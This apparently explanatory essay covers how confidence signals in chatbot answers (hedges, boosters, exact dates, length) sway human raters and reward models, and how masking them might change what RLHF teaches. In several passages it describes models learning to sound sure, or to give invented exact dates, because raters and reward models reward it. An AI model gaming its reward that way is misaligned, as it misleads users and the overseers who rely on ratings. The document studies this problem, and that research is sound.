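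Checkable details are useful only to people who check them. In the citation experiment, 58% of the people who saw five links looked at one at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw a single link. People may check more when there are more links, though five links are also easier to pass the mouse over by accident. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, and when they checked answers with random citations, they trusted them no more than answers with no citations. Either checking exposed the bad links or people checked the answers they already doubted.

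A rater with three minutes per answer, like those Wen and colleagues recruited, may have time to check only one detail. If she picks the bridge's first-week passenger count, she may find no surviving record to check it against.

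## Do these signals change ratings and what models learn?

Most of the experiments so far measured how much people trusted an answer or relied on it. Training depends on the score or choice a rater records, which could differ from that trust or reliance. For example, a rater might notice how sure an answer sounds and still mark it down for being wrong.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects which errors raters catch. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly with style instructions that the raters never saw. The assertive instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable". The cautious one asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer. Two others asked for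 complex or simple language, and a baseline set had no style instruction.

This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, a second group checked them for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers told the second group to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

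The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Style instruction | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers judged the cautious answers the least accurate of the three sets, but the researchers found them the most accurate. The crowdworkers also missed errors they could have found without looking anything up. Some answers misrepresented the request, for example by changing a detail of the article they were summarizing. The researchers found this problem in 19.3% of assertive answers, and the crowdworkers in only 2.6%. For cautious answers, the figures were 14.6% and 8.5%.

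The researchers' percentages correspond to only about 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the differences in true accuracy could be due to chance. The researchers could also see the tone of the answers they checked, which could have influenced their judgments. It is safer to conclude that crowdworkers found fewer errors in assertive answers, although nothing suggests that those answers had fewer.

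An earlier part of the study, with 900 answers, suggests how tone could have this effect. Crowdworkers sometimes rated answers that belonged to a different request. They rightly marked these answers down for relevance, but they also judged them less factual, even though the mismatch doesn't affect whether a statement is true. A poor general impression seems to have lowered their factuality ratings, and a good impression could raise them. Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did.

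Across the 1,500 answers, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since raters may find good answers more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because it asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" and a well-argued answer is persuasive whatever its tone. The average scores are easier to interpret. Cautious answers scored worst, while assertive ones scored only slightly above the baseline, so raters seem to have penalized doubt more than they rewarded extra certainty.

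### What the style instructions changed

Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from the error comparison, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which probably helps explain why they contained fewer errors.

In one example, Cohere's Command 52B model was asked for a sloe gin recipe. With no style instruction, it listed quantities and spices. With the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and offered to explain regular gin. A mask could delete the admission of ignorance, but the rater would still see a response about regular gin rather than sloe gin. With the assertive instruction, the model gave quantities and a method that differed from the first recipe.

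Assertiveness was also hard to separate from complexity. Raters tended to find answers in simple language less assertive, and cautious answers less complex. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, so the complex answers may have been somewhat more accurate, but crowdworkers found errors at nearly the same rate in both.

The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of several signals, including hedges, length, the number of claims and willingness to answer. It can't show how much of that effect comes from explicit markers, or how much would remain if they were removed.

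Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence about training. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Command 52B, which Cohere also trained on preference scores but by a different method, sounded less assertive for its quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that high quality does not require a very assertive tone.

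### Markers in preference data

Zhou and colleagues found no sign that raters prefer certainty phrases, or boosters, in four public preference datasets of the kind developers use for training. Boosters were slightly less common in the answers that raters chose (2.72%) than in those they rejected (2.95%). In direct comparisons, plain text won 9% more often than text with boosters.

Hedges were more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). Raters may have been partly right to reject hedged answers, because models sometimes hedge when they are wrong. The datasets can't show whether raters disliked the hedge or the answer that came with it.

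Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model that developers had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps imply that a rater would choose a plain opening over a booster 96% of the time and over a hedge 99.7% of the time, which are much stronger preferences than the raters actually showed.

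Some of this difference may come from the test, because a reward model rarely scores a reply that stops before the answer. But if the scores are typical, a slight preference among raters can become a strong incentive for the chatbot.

The same scores could explain something that otherwise looks odd. When prompted to express their certainty, the base models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more hedges than boosters, while the versions with RLHF used more boosters. This doesn't require raters to like boosters. A model that has to choose between the two will learn to use the one that costs less. (OpenAI and Meta used their own preference data for these models, so the public datasets are only a rough guide to what their raters preferred.)

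These results suggest that masking boosters would remove little unwanted reward, because raters barely rewarded them. Masking hedges would remove the penalty raters gave them, but also any information they gave about the answer.

### What else do reward models favour?

Reward models can also favour features that remain after certainty phrases are masked. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared people's choices with those of reward models and chatbots acting as judges. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers.

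The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

Reward models chose vague answers far more often than people did, which is evidence against the idea that training always rewards precision. In the paper's example, the vague answer says that exercise "supports health", while the specific one says that it reduces visceral fat. However, the vague answers also tended to make more claims, so the models may have been responding to the number of claims rather than the lack of detail. The experiment also did not test dates, and a reward model may treat an exact date differently from a specific explanation of a health benefit.

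The rewrites also mix in other signals. The longer version of one answer about exercise adds a more precise detail, "at least 30 minutes daily", and a hedge, "may experience". Bharadwaj and colleagues did not ask how confident any version sounded. Jargon can give an impression of expertise, as they note, but a preference for lists may have nothing to do with confidence.

Their analysis of the training data does support the idea that reward models exaggerate raters' habits. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's. To find out what a chatbot will learn from masked ratings, developers would therefore have to test the reward model as well as the raters.

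Developers have tried hardest to correct for length, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. An older model favoured long answers, while efforts to remove that bias could make a reward model score short wrong answers above correct ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a nonlinear relationship between length and reward, so a fixed penalty per word may be too large at some lengths and too small at others.

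### Could confidence move into other signals?

If raters see only answers with certainty phrases masked, they can no longer reward "definitely", but they can still reward an exact year such as "1847". A chatbot trained on their choices might then learn to sound sure by giving exact years. According to this substitution argument, masking one signal leads training to strengthen the others.

The argument needs several things to be true:

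- Raters reward the remaining signals even when the answer is wrong.
- The reward model learns this preference from their choices.
- The chatbot can produce those signals without knowing more. It can do this easily with an invented date or an extra paragraph.
- The mask makes the remaining signals more rewarding or easier to increase than they were before.

The evidence for the first three is reasonable, though it varies by signal. The fourth is easy to overlook. Exact dates might spread during training because raters like them, in which case they would have spread without a mask too. The mask would then have failed to remove a signal, but it would not have caused any substitution.

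Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a simplified mathematical model that helps to separate these cases. Suppose a chatbot earns a reward w₁ for each unit of certainty phrasing and w₂ for each unit of exact detail. In its answers before training, both features follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of ρ. Training raises the reward but penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a strength of β. The average amount of detail then rises by

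Increase in detail = (w₂ + ρw₁) / β

A perfect mask for certainty phrases sets w₁ to zero, which changes the increase in detail by −ρw₁/β. If the two features are unrelated, ρ is zero and the mask does not affect detail. If answers with certainty phrases also tend to be detailed, ρ is positive and the mask reduces the growth in detail, because rewarding certainty phrases had also encouraged detail. Detail grows faster after masking only if answers with certainty phrases tend to be less detailed, which makes ρ negative.

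Substitution can happen in two other ways. Raters who can no longer see certainty phrases may pay more attention to dates and figures, which raises w₂. Developers may also stop training once the chatbot has moved a fixed distance from its starting behaviour. In that case, if two features are unrelated and equally rewarded, removing the reward for one lets the other grow √2 times as much, or about 41% more than before.

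### The closest evidence

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a real model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and raised the penalty from 0 to 8 points per 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, with discrimination falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

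Training without the length penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty must be responsible. The proposed explanation is that hedges take up words, so penalizing length discourages them. This fits the simplified model, in which substitution requires two features that pull against each other. With the penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, and the model was not significantly more likely to give in to a user who disagreed with it.

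This experiment shows that correcting one feature can change another, but it doesn't test masking. The researchers penalized length, an implicit signal, and explicit confidence rose. A certainty mask would do roughly the reverse, removing explicit confidence and leaving implicit signals. They also used a reward model with a penalty, not human raters who saw edited answers. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and accuracy may have fallen for a different reason, such as the model having less room to work out an answer.

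None of the studies described here trained one chatbot on ratings of masked answers and another on ratings of the originals, then compared how often each invents exact dates or adds unsupported detail. That comparison would provide direct evidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none had measured how confident the trained model's answers became. It is therefore plausible but undemonstrated that chatbots trained on masked answers replace certainty phrases with other confidence signals.

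It would also be easy to miss. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that changes another unwanted feature, even if the scores include a perfect measure of quality. The difference appears only in what the chatbot writes after training. (They count any change in another unwanted feature as substitution, including a decrease, so the proof doesn't predict that confidence will rise elsewhere.)

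Certainty phrases could still influence the reward model even if no rater sees them. Suppose raters judge masked answers but the developer trains the reward model on the originals. If hedged answers tend to be vague and raters prefer exact ones, the reward model may learn to penalize "probably" because it often appears in vague answers. The developer can avoid this by training the reward model on masked text, but must then also mask the chatbot's answers before the reward model scores them. Otherwise, the reward model will be scoring phrases that were absent from its training data.

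### Is a partial mask still useful?

Masking can be useful even if it leaves some confidence signals in place. In the earlier example, a surer tone that won 60 comparisons in 100 added about 0.41 points of reward. If an exact year adds the same amount, masking the tone removes half of the total. Raters would then have to choose the answer with the exact year about 69 times in 100 to restore that total. They could therefore rely somewhat more on the year after masking, and sounding sure would still earn less reward than before.

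Attempts to correct reward models give this reply some support. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained theirs on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery. The reward models had not been favouring those two features more than people did, so the correction went too far.

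Lamparth and colleagues found similar results in their survey of 30 works. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth's team re-tested the methods. Another twelve reported that the trained model's answers improved, but didn't include enough measurements to rule out side effects. Partial corrections can evidently help, but a developer can't assume that a particular one will.

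Certainty phrases may be a less promising target to mask than jargon or vagueness. A mask would help mostly by removing the penalty on hedges, but some of that penalty is deserved when the hedged answer is weak. If a mask hides hedges throughout training, the chatbot isn't rewarded for placing them accurately, so developers would need another way to teach it when to express doubt.

The total reward for sounding sure also doesn't fully measure harm, because some signals do more damage than others. Adding "definitely" doesn't change a claim's chance of being right, but narrowing "the 1840s" to "1847" in the earlier bridge example cut that chance from 37% to 4%. So even a small shift from certainty phrases to exact dates could make answers less accurate, unless raters have the time and sources to check the dates.

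## What should a masking interface remove?

A mask should change how sure an answer sounds without changing the claims the rater is judging. A signal is safe to remove only if removing it doesn't change the circumstances in which the answer would be true. How well the signal indicates accuracy also matters, because hiding good evidence makes the answer harder to judge.

### A test for each signal

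The table applies this test to the signals in the bridge example.

| Signal | Is the answer true in the same circumstances without it? | What the rater loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitely" | Nearly always | Little, unless the model saves the word for answers it gets right |
| "Probably" | No, because "probably 1847" can be a fair summary of the evidence even if the bridge opened in 1843 | A warning |
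| "I think" | Yes, as far as the bridge is concerned | A warning |
| "No ticket records survive" | No, because a claim disappears | A reason to doubt the passenger figure |
| "1847", if the mask changes it to "the 1840s" | No, because the decade is right in more cases | The year, which may be well supported |
| "12,400 passengers" | No, because a claim disappears | Something to check |
| Padding | Yes | Nothing |

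Removing even "definitely" can change what a sentence claims. "The records do not definitely date the bridge to 1847" leaves the date open, but without "definitely" it means that the records don't give that date at all. A mask therefore has to skip boosters that follow a negative.

Deleting "probably" doesn't change the grade if a rater ignores the word and grades only the date. If the bridge opened in 1843, "probably 1847" and "1847" are both wrong under that rule. But the rule also gives a model no credit for a warranted warning, so it discards the information in "probably" even before the mask removes the word.

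Emphatic words can also be part of the claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) recall in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that Google's Bard chatbot said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so almost two decades earlier, so the sentence is true only without "very first".

Caveats are easy to mistake for tone. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on papers rewritten to sound more confident or more measured. The prompt for the measured version includes instructions to use qualifiers and "boundary language" and to preserve what the paper reports. But limiting a conclusion to English text narrows the claim, so adding or removing such a limit changes more than the rhetoric.

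### Six masks on one answer

This fuller version of the bridge answer includes a hedge and a caveat, so that there is something for each mask to remove: "The bridge definitely opened in 1847. It probably carried 12,400 passengers in its first week, although no ticket records survive." Suppose the bridge actually opened in 1843 and carried 11,900 passengers in its first week.

| Mask | What the rater sees |
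|---|---|
| Delete boosters only | "The bridge opened in 1847. It probably carried 12,400 passengers in its first week, although no ticket records survive." |
| Delete all markers | "The bridge opened in 1847. It carried 12,400 passengers in its first week, although no ticket records survive." |
| Rewrite in a uniform style | "The bridge opened in 1847. An estimated 12,400 passengers crossed it in its first week, but the ticket records are lost." |
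| Round the numbers | "The bridge definitely opened in the 1840s. It probably carried about 12,000 passengers in its first week, although no ticket records survive." |
| Cut to 15 words | "The bridge definitely opened in 1847. It probably carried 12,400 passengers in its first week." |
| Show one claim at a time | "The bridge definitely opened in 1847." Next screen: "The bridge probably carried 12,400 passengers in its first week." Next screen: "No ticket records survive." |

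**Deleting boosters** removes one word and leaves the exact year, the passenger figure, the hedge and the caveat. The year is still wrong, and it may sound just as certain, because people rely on plain statements about as much as on boosted ones.

Deleting all confidence markers turns a cautious estimate of 12,400 passengers into an unqualified claim. If 12,400 was the best estimate available, this replaces a fair statement with a false one. The caveat that the records are missing remains because it contains no listed word, so the rater sees the figure stated as fact, followed by that caveat, and may blame the model for the contradiction.

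**Rewriting in a uniform style** can give many different results, and the table shows only one example. That example subtly changes the meaning, because "an estimated" implies that somebody made an estimate, and "the ticket records are lost" implies that there once were some. If the bridge company never issued tickets, "No ticket records survive" is true and the rewritten version is false. The exact year and the passenger figure still suggest knowledge.

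**Rounding** makes both wrong numbers right. A rater who looks up the date will approve the rounded answer, and training will then reward the chatbot for having written "1847". Rounding also hides differences between answers. If one chatbot writes 1843 and another writes 1847, the rater sees "the 1840s" twice and cannot prefer the correct one. Replacing a correct date with its decade keeps the answer correct, but other kinds of rounding can make a true claim false. If there were 12,100 passengers, rounding "fewer than 12,400" to "fewer than 12,000" would make the claim false.

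**Cutting to equal length** removes whatever comes last, which here is the caveat. If the answer had begun with the caveat, the mask would have removed part of the passenger claim instead. A cut can make an answer true by removing a false claim at the end, or make it false by removing a condition such as "if the plaque is right". A model could shorten the answer more intelligently, but it would need to recognise which words matter. One prompt in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tells a model to make answers as concise as possible without changing the core meaning or correcting errors, and to eliminate unnecessary comments. A model could easily mistake a caveat for an unnecessary comment.

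**Showing one claim at a time** keeps the rater from being impressed by an answer's length or number of claims, but exact numbers still have their effect. The rater can no longer judge whether the answer is complete, and caveats are separated from the figures they qualify. If the split is accurate, each claim keeps its meaning, but the overall verdict can change. An answer with one wrong claim out of three is false as a whole, but when split it gets two passes and one fail.

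Only deleting boosters and separating claims normally leave every claim as the model made it, and neither makes "1847" any less exact.

### How far rewriting shifts certainty

A uniform rewrite can change sentence structure and tone, which a word list cannot. But the rewriting model may also change the strength of a claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

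The researchers gave five language models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for The New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its source and judged which expressed the main finding with more certainty. It made every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

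| Task | Rewrites with a shift in certainty, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite it as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Most of the models raised the certainty of a text 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the feature to the disease without the hedge. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally on the scientific sentences, and Llama more often lowered it on the medical ones.

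The percentages depend on the judge. To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty of sentence pairs drawn from a set of 240. The judge agreed with the group's average better than a typical individual did (a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.34). But people agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), and the researchers counted even slight shifts, so many raters would probably miss some of the changes. The figures for news rewriting also reflect the habits of journalism, although human-written news versions of the same findings shifted in only 23.9% of cases.

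Larger models did not solve the problem. On news rewriting, the shift rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 nano's. On medical text, Claude Haiku had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An interface should therefore not pass an answer through several rewriting steps.

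The researchers also added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. With all three, the average shift rate on scientific sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Upward and downward shifts became about equally common. This balance does little to help a rater comparing two answers, because if each has a 40% chance of shifting, independently of the other, at least one will shift in 64% of pairs.

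Masking would also be a harder task than the ones in those prompts, because the rewrite would have to make "definitely" and a plain statement sound alike while keeping the doubt in "probably". Belem and colleagues tested neither that instruction nor rewrites of chatbot answers.

### Evaluations that already restyle answers

Some evaluations rewrite texts before anyone judges them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model rewrite research proposals in one style. The first author read every human proposal to confirm that the rewrite had kept its content. Then 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had thought of them. In a small check, experts trying to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

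That check shows that the rewrite hid who had written a proposal, but not that the proposals sounded equally confident. A reader can find one text more confident than another without knowing where either came from. Reading every rewrite by hand was feasible only because there were so few. A project with hundreds of thousands of comparisons could check a sample at most.

Si and colleagues suspected that extra examples and implementation details could subtly signal quality, so they gave people and the model the same template, with fields for the method, the experiment plan and a fallback plan. This made the amount of detail more similar without deleting any. A developer could similarly ask every chatbot for a date, the evidence for it and any reason for doubt.

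*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a stricter method for testing language models as judges. A model merges two candidate answers into one style, so that they are identical except in the essence of the answer. This would work well for "1843" and "1847", but it can't equalise "1847" and "the 1840s", because they differ only in exactness.

Other experiments with model judges suggest that restyling only partly helps. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined models' tendency to favour their own answers. Rewriting both answers in an "attractive" style cut one Llama model's score for this bias from 18.7% to 7.2%, and a humorous style cut a Qwen model's from 8.4% to 5.9%. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) likewise reports that a method for suppressing style in research ideas left some instability in their rankings.

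Sometimes style does not cause a model's grading errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a model had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format. The model still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least that much.

These results may not carry over to human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared model and human judges on 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five model judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A restyling method that removes most of a model's bias could therefore have much less effect on human raters, who had less of that bias to begin with.

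### What it costs to hide hedges

If raters never see hedges, they cannot reward a chatbot for placing them well. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first hedges 20 of its 30 wrong answers and 10 of its right ones, while the second never hedges. A rater who knows the correct answers gives 1 point for an unhedged right answer, −1 for an unhedged wrong one and 0 for any hedged answer. The first chatbot scores 60 − 10 = 50 and the second scores 70 − 30 = 40, but if the interface masks the hedges, both score 40.

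How much is lost depends on whether real hedges are this informative. Two studies tested this using each model's own meanings for its terms. If a model used "perhaps" for answers it was nearly sure of, for example, a reader who knew this could still learn from the word.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, compared markers with accuracy across seven models and seven sets of questions. If a model was right in 80% of its "fairly certain" answers on one set, they took "fairly certain" to mean 80% and tested that value on other questions. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points on new questions from the same set and about 18 on questions from a different set. The ranking of the markers by accuracy also changed a good deal from set to set, with an average rank correlation of 0.21.

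The low error within a set is of limited use because most markers had similar accuracy and so did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. But the more accurate models used their markers more consistently, which suggests that hedges may become more informative as models improve.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared uncertainty markers with internal confidence in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They asked each question several times and, for a given sentence in one answer, measured the share of the other answers that did not contradict it. They defined a marker's meaning as the average share for the sentences that contained it. Predictions of this share from the markers' meanings were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on the same task and by 12 to 29 on a different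 one.

Here the order of the markers seemed much steadier, with a rank correlation between tasks of at least 0.68 for most models. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for one small Qwen model. For many models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge at all provides more reliable information than which hedge it has.

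A mask could replace every hedge with the same phrase, such as "The model is unsure", instead of deleting it. Raters would still see a warning, but they would not see whether the model wrote "maybe" or "I believe". People respond to those phrases very differently, but models do not use them consistently. Hedged answers would still be at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage would no longer depend on which phrase the model chose.

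Both studies are limited as guides to ordinary chatbots because the researchers prompted the models to express their certainty, and Liu and Cohan allowed at most one marker per sentence. A hedge can also reflect a model's internal confidence without predicting whether its answer is correct. The evidence supports keeping hedges as a rough warning, but not treating "fairly certain" as a fixed probability.

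### The case against rounding

An exact figure can suggest more knowledge than a model has, but Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* against rounding it, even when the estimate is very uncertain. If the best guess is 12%, rounding it to 10% removes information and introduces an error into any later calculation.

Lewis argues that even the last digit of a rough guess can be worth keeping. He cites research on forecasting tournaments, in which rounding forecasts into seven levels made the scores of even mediocre forecasters significantly worse. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only the best forecasters, though he thinks it probably hurt the others too, by an amount too small to detect. He suggests keeping the number and adding its resilience, meaning how much it would be likely to move with more work. For example, a forecaster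 could give 12% and add that another five hours of work might move it 6 points up or down.

A mask that rounds every date adds the most error to the most reliable dates. In the bridge example, suppose a reader takes "the 1840s" to mean about 1845, two years from the model's best guess of 1847. If the evidence leaves a standard deviation of 10 years, rounding raises the typical error (the root mean square) only from 10 years to 10.2. If the model has a good record and the standard deviation is 0.3 years, rounding raises the typical error from 0.3 years to about 2.

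Lewis is writing about sincere best guesses, but a chatbot's "1847" may not be one. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when a man named Mark Bils was born. The answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958, the correct year. The model seems to have added a day and month because full dates are a familiar format. A masking interface could remove them without losing anything of value.

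A mask cannot distinguish invented digits from known ones using a single answer, but a model can generate several answers and compare them. Yona, Aharoni and Geva had Google's PaLM 2-M answer each question several times and then state what its answers had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". The share of wrong answers fell from 50% to around 36%, and the share of answers that were correct but less specific rose from about 5% to about 20%. PaLM 2-M is an old model, but the result shows how many errors a model can avoid by answering less specifically.

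Goren and colleagues applied the same idea to long answers from newer models, including GPT-5.2. The model splits its answer into single claims, states its confidence in each, and replaces only the doubtful ones with vaguer versions. To measure what remains, the researchers ask how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

Information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind)

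Wikidata, a public database, listed about 12.4 million people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The bridge example uses a hypothetical list of 100,000 bridges, of which 1,000 opened in the 1840s and 100 in 1847. The year scores 0.6, the decade 0.4 and a deleted date 0, so rounding the year to the decade keeps two-thirds of the information.

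Making doubtful claims vaguer led to fewer errors than deleting them. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the error rate was about 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on questions from other subjects. In a separate comparison, human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though the strength of the preference varied with the model that wrote them. This should partly reassure developers who worry that raters always favour the more exact answer.

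It therefore matters whether the chatbot or the interface does the rounding. If the chatbot says "the 1840s", the rater is judging the chatbot's own claim, and approval rewards it for claiming only what its evidence supports. But if an interface changes "1847" to "the 1840s", the chatbot is rewarded for caution it didn't show. Lewis's remedy also has to come from the chatbot, because only the chatbot can base "1847, give or take ten years" on its evidence.

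### Alternatives that leave the text intact

Developers can also show raters the original answer and correct for its style afterwards. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes already do this, using an extended Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + γ × style difference))

The coefficient γ measures how much a difference in style, such as length, affects votes. The scores then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. This adjustment has been the default on Arena.ai's leaderboard since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026). It covers answer length and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models by clinicians, also adjusts for whether an answer includes citations.

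These features don't include hedges, exact numbers or caveats. A developer could add them, but correcting for exact numbers is risky. If models that know more also give more exact dates, the formula may count some of the votes they earned by being right as votes for exactness, and lower their scores unfairly. An independent measure of accuracy would help separate the two, though somebody would have to check the answers first.

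A statistical correction also applies only to the people and answers used to estimate it. In *RSI Arena*, the effect of length was 0.394 at one stage and 0.169 at another, where the margin of error included zero. Adjusted scores still reflect every preference that nobody measured, so *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French leaderboard, warns that they are not "pure skill". Correcting the scores also doesn't help the rater notice a wrong date.

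Another option is to collect separate scores for accuracy and expression. One rater could judge whether the bridge opened in 1847 after seeing the claim without its markers. A second could see the original wording and the first rater's verdict, then judge whether the model had expressed the right amount of doubt. Using different people helps because Hosking and colleagues found that a poor general impression of an answer can affect judgments of its accuracy. The mask can then protect the accuracy score while still letting developers reward well-placed hedges.

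Exactness can have its own score too. Yona, Aharoni and Geva list the correct answers to a question from most to least specific. An answer that matches any of them counts as accurate, and its informativeness is

e^−λ(i − 1)

where i is its position on the list and λ controls how quickly vaguer answers lose value. A wrong answer gets 0. With λ at 0.5, the correct year would score 1 and the correct decade 0.61. A chatbot whose evidence gives "1847" a 4% chance of being right and "the 1840s" a 37% chance can expect 0.04 for the year and about 0.22 for the decade. It does better by giving the decade, and it would do better with the year if it had a reliable record. A rater without the correct answer cannot apply this score, however.

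The remaining option is to give raters more help with checking. Goren and colleagues built a program that searches Wikipedia for evidence on one claim at a time. On 500 claims hand-labelled by the researchers, it had a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905. An interface could show raters the passages such a program finds. It should show these along with the verdict, because the program counts a claim as unsupported when it finds no evidence. An obscure but accurate passenger count would therefore get the same verdict as an invented one.

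Time is harder to provide. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a follow-up to the study of research proposals, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a proposal, and other experts then reviewed the results. Few rating projects could spend nearly that long on every answer. But a developer could have a random sample of answers checked thoroughly and use the results to estimate how often raters working more quickly favour an answer that merely sounds sure.

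## How can one test whether masking worked?

Suppose a mask turns "The bridge definitely opened in 1847" into "The bridge opened in 1847". A developer may want to know whether any certainty phrases remain, whether the answer still sounds sure, and whether raters are better at noticing that the date is wrong. Each question needs its own test, because an answer can sound just as sure after every certainty phrase is deleted, and raters may not find more errors even if it sounds less sure.

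The evidence on the central question is indirect, because no study described here deleted the certainty phrases from chatbot answers and then measured both how sure the answers sounded and how often people approved the wrong ones.

### Looking for leftover phrases

The easiest check is to run a detector over the masked text. The detector has to search for more than the phrases on the mask's own list, because any mask will pass a test that uses the same list. Liu and Cohan instead prompt a language model to extract every expression of confidence. Their examples include "all signs point to", "is what comes to mind" and "sounds familiar", which a typical word list would miss.

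If a check of the masked text finds no certainty phrases, other signals of confidence may still remain. Even a scorer such as the one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* would not flag an exact year, which can also signal confidence.

The answers may also contain few certainty phrases to mask. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and only 2.1% were assertive. Masking certainty phrases would have left nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers unchanged.

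### The closest experiments

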